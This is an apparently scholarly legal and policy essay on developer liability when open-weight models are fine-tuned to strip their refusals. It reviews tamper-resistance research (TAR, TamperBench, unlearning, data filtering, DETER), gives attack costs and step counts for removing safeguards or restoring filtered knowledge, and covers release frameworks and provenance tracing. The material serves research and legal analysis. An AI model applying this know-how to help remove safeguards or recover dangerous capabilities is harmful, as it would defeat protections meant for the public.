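To win a design claim, V has to point to a safer design that D could have used. Researchers have tried to build one with two goals. The first is to keep a model refusing even after someone fine-tunes it. The second is to leave the model without the knowledge needed to help, even if a modifier removes its refusals. Both are called tamper resistance, meaning the effort needed to remove a model's safeguards or restore a capability left out of it.

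Neither goal is fully achievable. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious. Researchers usually measure that work in tokens of text or in steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples.

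### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known early attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. The developer then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, checks how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the original weights so that more would survive the next attack. This is repeated hundreds of times, while also training the model to keep its other abilities.

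The researchers applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and then attacked it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, typically for 500 steps. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert subjects that are close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Score with no defence | Score with TAR, after attacks | General accuracy lost to TAR |
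|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

The attacks recovered little of the knowledge, but the model lost an average of 10.6 points on unrelated subjects, which is a large loss for customers who will never ask about weapons.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 63.9% of the time against the TAR version, which was also noticeably worse at conversation.

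Even the better results did not hold up under further testing. Tamirisa's team had admitted that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning it had not been trained to resist. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qi and colleagues repeated the tests of TAR and another defence, RepNoise, changes as small as a different random seed or set of training examples overturned the original conclusions.

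### TamperBench

Part of the problem was that the developers of each defence chose their own attacks and measures of success. In February 2026 Hossain, Kowal and colleagues published a common test, *TAMPERBENCH*. They ran it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. The nine kinds of tampering included ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data as well as deliberate attacks. For each model and attack, the software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

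The test scores harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model answers a harmful request. It measures general ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score. This condition is sensible because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason would be little use to someone like U.

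Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The Llama model without any added defence reached 0.88. TAR lowered that to 0.76, but the TAR version scored only about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. Another defence, CRL, made no difference against deliberate attacks but gave some protection against accidental loss of safeguards. After harmless fine-tuning, the average score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it.

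Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and tested each on three models. TAR performed slightly better than the others, lowering the average harmfulness score under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, but it had no effect on the other two. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune or SDD, the two models that already had safety training scored within 0.04 of their undefended versions. CTRL and T-Vaccine destroyed most of the Llama models' general ability, and attackers could still raise the harmfulness score to 0.70 or higher.

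The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Once the researchers had tuned its settings, Booster cut one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like this might help a business whose training data contain a little harmful material by mistake. It would not stop M, who could use any amount of harmful data.

D's model, with 70 billion weights, is larger than any of these. The researchers attacked an undefended Llama model of the same size, which reached 0.93, but they did not test a defended one. Their results therefore give no reason to assume that a defence that fails on a small model would work on a large one.

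### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Zloczower and colleagues ran an existing attack for longer, which is simpler than devising a new one. They surveyed fifteen defences and found two strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all. Others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a harmful model too damaged to use.

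The researchers tested six of the fifteen defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, training each model for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. On one Llama model, with the most aggressive setting, all six defended versions finished with harmfulness scores within about 0.01 of the undefended version's. Their explanation is that every defence prepares for an attacker who trains for a limited time, but once the developer has published the weights, a real attacker decides how long to train.

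The one partial exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the harmfulness of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But the defended Zephyr started with a general score of 0.43, against 0.66 for the ordinary version. On a Qwen model with the same defence, harmfulness rose but general ability fell by almost half, which a developer might reasonably count as a success. Each test was run only once, with one set of harmful examples, so the exception may not hold up against a longer attack.

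Together with TamperBench, this is fairly strong evidence that D could not have made its refusals durable. The two teams used different attacks and tested mostly different defences, and neither found a defence that worked across models while leaving them useful.

### Removing knowledge after training

A developer can instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model so that its internal activity becomes close to noise when the input concerns the unwanted subject and stays the same otherwise.

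RMU looks effective until someone fine-tunes the model. In Tamirisa's experiments, it reduced the biology score from 70.5% to 31.2% and lowered general accuracy by only 1.5 points. After fine-tuning attacks, the biology score rose back to 64.9% on average.

Fine-tuning can undo unlearning, probably because the model still has the knowledge. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes research concluding that unlearning is no more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mainly hide what a model knows. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a study in which attackers recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. An unlearned model may therefore do badly on tests of that knowledge until fine-tuning restores it, much as fine-tuning can make a model trained to refuse start answering.

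Unlearning may also remove more harmless knowledge than the usual tests detect. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the standard test for lost ability contains few questions close to the forgotten subject. A model could lose a good deal of harmless microbiology knowledge and still score well overall.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes training a new model to imitate the unlearned one, so that the copy picks up the visible behaviour without the hidden abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes that work as a proof of concept, with models of at most 500 million weights and attacks of at most 500 steps. A developer would also have to pay to train the second model.

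### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien's team approached the problem more directly, by filtering material on biological threats out of the training data. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to the subject. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

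They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the hardest format of the biological-threat questions, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, so a business that adapts such a model for a help desk should not bring it back by accident.

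The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much computing, and expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, even though those are fairly harmless. Under the eight factors for convertible guns, filtering would add little to the time or equipment needed, but it would make the missing parts harder to get.

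How well filtering resists removal also depends on how it is done. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words inside them, using models of up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo word-level filtering as to undo the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as much to undo document-level filtering.

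Filtering training data may also suit specialised scientific models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse specifically at tasks involving viruses, and that the effect was greater in larger models. It calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

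### The challenge of October 2026

That ranking is now in dispute. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, one strictly filtered and one unfiltered. They put the filtered model through a preparatory step that took little compute and did not change its answers, then fine-tuned it for only 293 steps. It then got 69.3% of its training questions right, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the preparatory step, it had reached 58.5%.

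They also prepared the unfiltered model differently, which made it slower to attack than the filtered one even though they had not removed any knowledge from it. They argue that the resistance O'Brien's team measured may have had little to do with the knowledge missing from the filtered model.

According to one mathematical argument, how fast a model learns depends on how its weights respond to training as well as on what they already contain. The argument includes an example of a model that holds no information about a task and can still recover it in a single step. A developer therefore can't prove that a model is hard to retrain just by proving that the dangerous material is gone.

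The general point seems right, but the experiment is weaker evidence against filtering than it appears from the headline numbers. On questions the models had not trained on, the prepared filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54% against 60%). Each figure is an average of three runs that differed by several points. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to handle multiple-choice questions, an effect O'Brien's team suspected in one of their own tests. Rosati and colleagues have shown that 10,000 steps is not a guaranteed minimum, and that a clever attacker may need far fewer.

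### Suppressing a subject during training

The most promising new result appeared in November. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the training text, then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the discarded documents. These steps push the model away from the subject throughout training, while filtering alone only withholds the text.

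The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 113 million and about 1 billion weights. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed before a model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model could. For the largest model, the attacker needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to overcome filtering alone, and 150,000 when RMU was added to filtering. With suppression during training, the attacker needed 2.09 million, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone. At the smallest size the advantage was only threefold, so suppression during training seems to work better as models grow.

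The loss in performance was small on general text but larger elsewhere. The largest model did somewhat worse on general exam questions than one with filtering alone, and it lost more ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine. On medical exam questions, its advantage over word-level filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

These figures cannot be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the subject, the models and the definition of a successful attack were all different. They do show how little text an attack can require. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's training data, and anyone can download that much medical text for free. Outsiders have also had hardly any time to test the method, and TAR looked good at the same stage.

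### Why ignorance lasts longer than refusal, and where it fails

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge that remains in its weights, so someone fine-tuning the model only has to change how it responds. Teaching a model something it never learned takes more training and suitable material, and the person doing it may not know enough to tell whether the model has learned it correctly.

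Keeping a model ignorant of dangerous material does not help if someone supplies the missing knowledge with the question. O'Brien's team gave their models 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Another defence, called circuit-breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, and it stopped the models from using the passages. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the passages, none of the defences worked.

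O'Brien's team point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model would add little. That is a fair answer when the question is about a single fact, but it is less convincing for a capable model that can explain a technical paper to a beginner or combine what ten papers say.

Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Removing toxic text from the training data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic, and O'Brien's team suspect that filtering is similarly unreliable against a general willingness to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for some narrower topics. The filtering OpenAI applied to its 2025 open-weight model was ineffective in tests, but it is hard to know why because developers rarely say how much text they removed.

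V's case involves a cyberattack, the area with the least evidence for filtering. The filtering studies above deal with biology, medicine and proteins, and Casper's team treat the use of filtering against offensive hacking as an open question.

### What an expert witness could fairly say in December 2026

If V's lawyer asked an expert whether D could have built a model that kept refusing after M fine-tuned it, the expert should answer that no published method has done this reliably under independent attack without a serious loss of general ability. V would most likely point to TAR. In its best independent result, TAR modestly reduced the harmfulness of a model with 8 billion weights, but the model lost more than half its score on a general exam. D could hardly have sold or given away such a model as a useful product.

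The expert could be more positive if the harm had been biological. Filtering was already practical on a model with 6.9 billion weights in 2025, it added less than 1% to the computation, and O'Brien's team published their code. A developer of D's size could have done the same, and it would probably have made the missing knowledge harder to restore. Since October 2026, the expert would also have to say that nobody can reliably measure how much harder. Suppression during training might make the knowledge harder still to restore, but the expert should call this method experimental until someone has tried it on a model much larger than 1 billion weights and outsiders have attacked it.

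Timing also limits what D could have done, because filtering and suppression both have to happen during training. If D discovered the problem in a finished model, it would have to retrain the model from the start.

The expert could not point to a comparable success for hacking. The closest result is TAR's cybersecurity scores, but these come from its inventors' own tests, which later researchers found unreliable for TAR in general.

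Measuring this weakness is much easier than fixing it. Since February 2026, developers have been able to use the free TamperBench software to test how harmful a model becomes under each kind of tampering before they release it. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, describe a small patch that restores some of the safety a model has lost through fine-tuning, without further training. They do not claim that it resists an attacker who holds the weights, so it could help someone who removed safeguards by accident, like the firm with the help desk, but would not have stopped M.

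## What would count as reasonably resistant design

If no developer can build refusals that survive determined fine-tuning, a law that demanded them would forbid open release. A court or legislature could instead require developers to take easier precautions where they work, such as filtering the training text, and to find out what the model can do without its safeguards before publishing the weights. This requirement could take any of four forms.

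| Form | Who sets it | How someone proves compliance | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case weighing | A judge or jury, after the injury | Experts dispute whether a safer design was worth its cost | Follows the technology, but developers learn the answer late |
| Fixed threshold of effort | A legislature or agency | Testers try to strip the model within a set budget | Badly, because tools improve |
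| Required process | A legislature or agency, though developers now set their own | Test results and a record of the release decision | Fairly well, if testers use current methods |
| Safe harbour | A standards body, with a legislature granting the protection | A certificate | Depends on how often the body revises the standard |

### Weighing the risk against the cost

American judges often explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. Courts that weigh a product's risks against the cost of a safer design reason similarly.

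Suppose that D could have filtered dangerous biology out of its training text for $2 million, and that a stripped copy of its model might contribute to an attack causing $5 billion in losses. The result depends on how much filtering lowers the chance of that attack:

- If filtering cuts the chance by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 0.001 × $5 billion, or $5 million on average. That is more than $2 million, so reasonable care requires it.
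- If filtering cuts the chance by 0.02 percentage points, it saves 0.0002 × $5 billion, or $1 million. Reasonable care does not require it.

The two sides balance at 0.04 points, or one chance in 2,500.

Nobody can measure such small differences directly. A cut of 0.1 points would prevent one attack in every 1,000 releases like D's, and a cut of 0.02 points would prevent one in every 5,000. No court will ever have records of that many comparable releases. Experts would have to estimate the probability of an attack from scores on multiple-choice questions, which involves a lot of guesswork. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of five, which is enough to reverse the result.

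The cost is easier to estimate, and $2 million looks high for the computing alone. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For a model that took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, like OpenAI's, 1% would cost about $42,000 at $2 an hour. At that price, filtering would be worthwhile if it prevented one attack in every 120,000 or so releases. But the burden also includes the work of the specialists who decide what to remove, and the loss of help the model could have given honest biologists.

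V would still have to show that the filtering worked, because a precaution that changes nothing isn't worth even $42,000. When OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. But halving the text is a much weaker measure than removing every flagged document, so the comparison is little evidence about strict filtering.

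A court would also have to decide whose losses to count. If it counted only V's injury, valued at $10 million as before, a $2 million precaution would be worth its cost only if it cut the risk by at least 20 percentage points. The better approach is to count everyone D could have expected the release to endanger, because D's one decision affected all of them.

Other developers' models also complicate the calculation. If ten developers publish equally capable models without filtering, each can say that filtering its own model would have saved nobody, and each may be right. A court hearing one case at a time cannot easily solve this problem, but a legislature can require all ten to filter. OpenAI itself warns against looking only at marginal risk, because risk could reach a dangerous level over a series of releases even if no single release clearly raised it.

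Case-by-case weighing adapts as precautions improve. D could not win merely by showing that other developers took no more care than it did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radio receivers, although most owners did not supply them. But D finds out what the law required only after V has been hurt.

### A fixed threshold of effort

An agency could instead require a model's safeguards to withstand, for example, one competent programmer with $10,000 and a month to spend. D could check this before release. V could prove a breach by hiring an expert to remove the safeguards for less.

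The agency would first need to decide what kind of attacker the safeguards should resist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would choose a profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. This would stop a developer from seeing the results and then picking an attacker who fails. It would also show when two developers had tested for quite different threats.

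The effort needed to remove a safeguard is hard to measure. Casper and colleagues report that there is no standard tampering test and no agreed unit of effort. A count of fine-tuning steps can mislead a court, because thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers typically break the same kinds of defence within several hundred steps. An agency should therefore not accept a developer's own figure. Even with independent testers, a developer that knows the test in advance might build a superficial safeguard that passes it but resists few other attacks.

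*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* bases access partly on whether a system's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If testers show that the safeguards can be removed, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves to a more restricted tier until its developer supplies better evidence. Since no current method reliably prevents removal, this could restrict small teaching models that the same proposal wants to be widely available. Requiring safeguards to take a minimum amount of effort to remove makes sense only for models that would be dangerous without them.

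Thresholds also go out of date quickly, because removal tools keep getting easier to use. An attacker in 2028 will use that year's tools on weights that D published in 2026, so a safeguard that barely passes at release will probably fail later.

Writing a particular technique into law would be worse. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) described the defence TAR as promising but early-stage. Seven months later, TamperBench showed how poorly it worked. A law requiring TAR, if passed in between, would have forced developers to badly damage their models for very little protection.

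### Testing the model as an attacker would alter it

A required process could apply even if no resistant design exists. The developer would have to alter its own model as an adversary would, measure how dangerous the result is, and then decide whether and how to release it. V could win by showing that the developer skipped the crucial test, as the shield's maker did in *Hoover*, or ignored the test's results.

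The best-documented example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, published with the model in August 2025. Other developers had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI considered this inadequate because a determined attacker would not use the released version unmodified. It imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

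OpenAI first retrained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities hardly changed. OpenAI then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it used specialist data and trained the model to search the web. For hacking, it used 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

The biology training had a large effect, partly because the model no longer refused. The altered model scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed comparison model, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run further tests, in which the altered model performed about as well as o3. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than a leading Chinese open-weight model with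 web access.

The hacking training achieved little. The altered model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither could o3.

OpenAI gave gpt-oss dangerous training, compared it with rival open-weight models, and concluded that releasing it might add a small amount of biological risk. It says the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The rival models did not get the same training, so the comparison probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. But OpenAI used limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a real attacker might have made the model more dangerous. OpenAI also chose the tests, judged the results and made the decision while wanting to release a product.

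A second developer has since done something similar. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes how the company tested its Inkling models. Four outside organisations examined the models before release, and the company made versions that comply with harmful requests. Those versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models provide. The company says refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open release. It doesn't present its approach as a complete standard, and it hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow or stop a release.

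These examples matter in court even though no law required the tests. D could hardly call such testing impractical when other developers had done it and published the results. A small developer could fairly say that it cannot spend millions on a hypothetical attack. But it could still run the free TamperBench software and compare its model, with the safeguards removed, to others that people can already download.

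### The November 2026 framework

The most detailed proposal for a required process is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the developer Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues treat worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release, and want auditors to have full access to the weights. They then sort models into three zones:

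- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for copies that someone has stripped or trained to do harm. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer might give access to vetted researchers first, or keep the model on its own machines while it evaluates a wider release.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line for an unacceptable danger, such as one involving biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer suspends or postpones release.

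The threshold for dangerous capability should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot supervise an open model after release. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after a material change to the training data, training methods, model's tools or release plan. Retesting helps keep safety checks up to date for new models, but developers still cannot recall a model they have already released.

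The green zone is a better test than asking whether refusals are hard to remove, because the developer has to assume that someone will remove them and judge whether the result is tolerable. However, the framework is voluntary, and its zones rest on a broad judgement about the model, its likely users and society's defences, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. The framework also doesn't assign responsibility for an altered model, so V could use it to argue that D was careless but not to decide how to divide the blame.

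The framework uses Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Security partners tested the model before the company widened access and then published the weights. Copies without the safeguards soon appeared, but this doesn't prove that Z.AI was careless, because staged release didn't guarantee that the refusals would last. A court would want to know what the company had learned about GLM-5.3 without its safeguards and why it found the danger acceptable.

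American developers are also moving towards outside checks. On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord of voluntary safety commitments signed by six American companies, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards. The audits would help someone like V only if they covered altered copies of open models. No Chinese developer signed the accord, although Chinese companies make many of the most popular open-weight models.

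### Protection for developers who meet a standard

A safe harbour legally protects a developer that has met a published standard. In March 2024, the group Public Knowledge proposed one to NTIA in *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024). Developers could submit open models for testing and certification before release, and the law would treat a developer with a certified model as having met its duty of care. Certification would be optional, but a developer that went without it would be strictly liable for the reasonably foreseeable harm its model caused.

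With a certificate, D would probably defeat V's negligence claim. Without one, D might owe V the full damages however careful it had been, since attacks like U's are foreseeable. This gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would be harsh on a student who publishes a small model and cannot afford the tests. Garcia and colleagues want regulation to take account of a developer's resources, so they might accept a cheaper route to certification for harmless models.

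They compare certification with the safety rules for cars and medicines. The comparison with cars gives less support than they suggest, because under the federal car-safety statute, meeting the standards does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law. A more cautious safe harbour could similarly treat the certificate as creating only a presumption that D took reasonable care, which V could overcome by proving that D hid a test result or knew of a danger the standard did not cover.

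Renewal is another difficulty. Garcia and colleagues expect certificates to need periodic review as models change. A drug company that loses its approval can stop selling the drug and recall what is on the shelves. If D lost its certificate, it could stop distributing the model, but the copies already downloaded would keep working. When first certifying the model, the certifier would have to allow for better removal tools in the future, or assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

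Someone also has to write the standard. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a tiered system in which developers may release a model more openly as they demonstrate that it is safe. Ideally, they would put the rules into formal international standards, like those of ISO, but they think that process is too slow for AI. In the meantime, they want government AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds and document how to test for them, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Without common rules, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while a competitor publishes one just as capable.

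*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also favours an independent body, because developers can classify their own models quickly but nobody verifies the result, and thresholds set by regulators carry authority but are slow and coarse. An independent body would still need money and technical staff, and existing institutes have different priorities. A weak certifier could be worse than none, because its certificate would protect careless developers from people like V.

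For now, a required process combined with case-by-case weighing looks like the most workable standard. A legislature would set the capability level at which testing becomes compulsory. The developer would test the model with its safeguards removed, record what kind of attacker it had assumed, and take any precaution whose benefit clearly outweighed its burden. A court could then use evidence from before the release to judge the developer's decision. A safe harbour could follow once testers agree on what makes a good test.

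### When no resistant design exists

Even if D's design passes every test, D might still have been wrong to publish the model. If nothing could have kept M from removing the refusals, V can argue that D should have kept the weights private, released them later or published a less capable model.

Negligence law allows this argument, but it is harder to make under product law where courts require a reasonable alternative design. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a man was hurt diving into an above-ground pool with a slippery vinyl bottom. New Jersey's highest court held that a jury could find a product too dangerous to sell even if nobody could make a safer one. The state's legislature later confined that rule to a narrow exception, so V should not rely on it.

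The same weighing of risk against burden applies. The burden is now everything users would lose if D withheld the weights, including a hospital's ability to run the model on its own computers. The benefit is the harm avoided by not releasing a model whose safeguards can be removed. That benefit depends largely on marginal risk, so it is small if equally helpful models were already available and larger if D's was the first.

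Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This uncertainty helps D in a negligence case, because V carries the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would shift the burden to the developer by allowing open release only on credible evidence that it can control the risks. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them. That is a severe restriction to base on uncertain tests, and a legislature is better placed than a jury to decide when to impose it.

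### A model with no safeguards to strip

Suppose instead that D had never trained its model to refuse anything. M would have had nothing to remove, and U could have used the original model. A standard based only on how well safeguards resist removal would have nothing to measure and might even reward D for leaving them out. The safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measure would be close to zero, because the model would be as dangerous before tampering as after it.

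GLM-5.2 showed that this case is realistic. OpenAI also found that even the original gpt-oss never refused in its hacking tests. If a developer also publishes a dangerous base version, making refusals hard to remove from the other version makes little difference.

A standard should therefore apply to the most dangerous version that people can easily obtain, whether or not it ever had safeguards. D then gains nothing by omitting refusals. It also loses the protection of *Robinson*, because there was no safety feature to defeat, and it cannot blame M, who did not alter the model.

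Developers can sometimes reasonably leave out refusal training. A small model for studying grammar may not need it. For a capable model that the public can talk to, though, refusal training costs little and deters people who won't bother to look for a copy with the refusals removed. That benefit can justify the expense even though the training stops only some people.

### When resistance blocks legitimate research

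The better a safeguard resists removal, the more it obstructs people with good reasons to remove it, such as Hugging Face's investigators. Thinking Machines points out that researchers understand how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly.

Controlled access can reduce this drawback. Özcan and colleagues suggest an approach like that of medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers who agree to protect it. Others could use a sandbox, a closed environment for experimenting with a model without holding its weights. Thinking Machines recommends hosted fine-tuning, but it has a commercial interest because it sells such a service, Tinker.

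None of these options fully replaces open weights, because an investigator dealing with a break-in cannot wait weeks for approval. A court should therefore count the lost uses more heavily in a case about hacking than in one about dangerous viruses, where few people need the missing knowledge and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them.

Testers also need legal protection. Checking a developer's claim about resistance requires trying to remove the model's safeguards, and a process standard requires someone to make and study dangerous copies. If a legislature restricted models whose safeguards had been removed without exempting this work, courts would have only the developer's word to rely on.

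## Whether liability would reach the right people and reduce harm

However strong V's legal argument is, V must prove that U used a model stripped of its safeguards, that the model descended from D's, and that the attack would not have happened otherwise. V also needs a defendant who can pay. If liability is also meant to prevent future attacks, the prospect of paying damages must change someone's behavior.

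### Tracing M's copy back to D

The second fact is often the easiest to prove, because people who upload stripped models usually advertise which model they started from. The examples Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face had names that included GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1. But uploaders can give a model any name, so V would want evidence from the model itself.

A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, would not connect M's copy to D's model, because changing even one weight changes the hash. Watermarks, identifying marks that some developers build into a model, must be added before release. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) cites a survey in which no watermarking scheme reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of a model's weights). Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model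 families of 2025, and none mentioned any measure for tracing copies.

V would therefore probably rely on features a model already has. Thakur and Khoury multiply together the weights within each layer, subtract a pattern that all trained models of this type share, and compare what is left. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. On small test models, the method separated every altered descendant from every unrelated model. It also correctly distinguished three public descendants of Llama 2 from seven public models that shared only its architecture.

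D's lawyer would raise three limits of the method. It shows that two models share an ancestor but not which came first, although release dates would usually settle that. It treats a model trained from scratch to imitate D's model as unrelated. Its formal guarantee against a false match depends on how many unrelated models the expert can use for comparison. With seven, it guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight.

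Another method identifies models by how they process requests they would refuse, so removing a model's safeguards is likely to make the method less reliable. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) reports that the method matched all 76 altered models tested to the right family. For two models with broken safeguards, similarity to the original fell to about 0.5. This was still well above the 0.1 or less between unrelated models, but two models are limited evidence.

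M's change was small, which helps V. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that long further training and heavy pruning can disguise a model's weights, but M needed neither. An expert who had M's file could probably link it convincingly to D's model.

### Which model U used

U's part is harder to prove because U ran the model privately. If the police seize U's computer and find the model, a hash becomes useful again. U downloaded M's copy without altering it, so the two files should have the same hash. H's download records might then show when U got it.

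Without the computer, V may have only the attack code or messages U left behind. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a way to trace a model from its output. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. If a suspect model's predictions follow the order in which D's model saw its training text, the suspect model probably descends from D's. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models that they could query directly. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match arising by chance was less than about one in 100 million.

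The researchers also tested text alone. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but only if someone repeats the last part of the original training several times on reshuffled data. A version that needs less computation requires several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most attackers leave behind. Both versions require D's record of the order of its training data, which V would have to obtain through the court. The method also can't distinguish M's copy from another descendant of D's model, or from D's original answering a clever prompt. V might still have a case against D, but the claims against M and H would fail.

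Other methods that work by questioning a model are less dependable. In Xu and Sheng's comparison, two that use secret answers planted in the model succeeded only 52% and 58% of the time. *Stemma* (2026) presents a newer method that needs no access to the weights, and reports that the signals earlier methods use may shift when someone adapts a model.

V also can't assume that a criminal who used "uncensored" AI used an open-weight model. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal, a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals. Researchers found in August 2026 that Kriminal was reselling access to Grok, a closed commercial model, with Grok's restrictions bypassed.

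### Fewer records and a safer defendant

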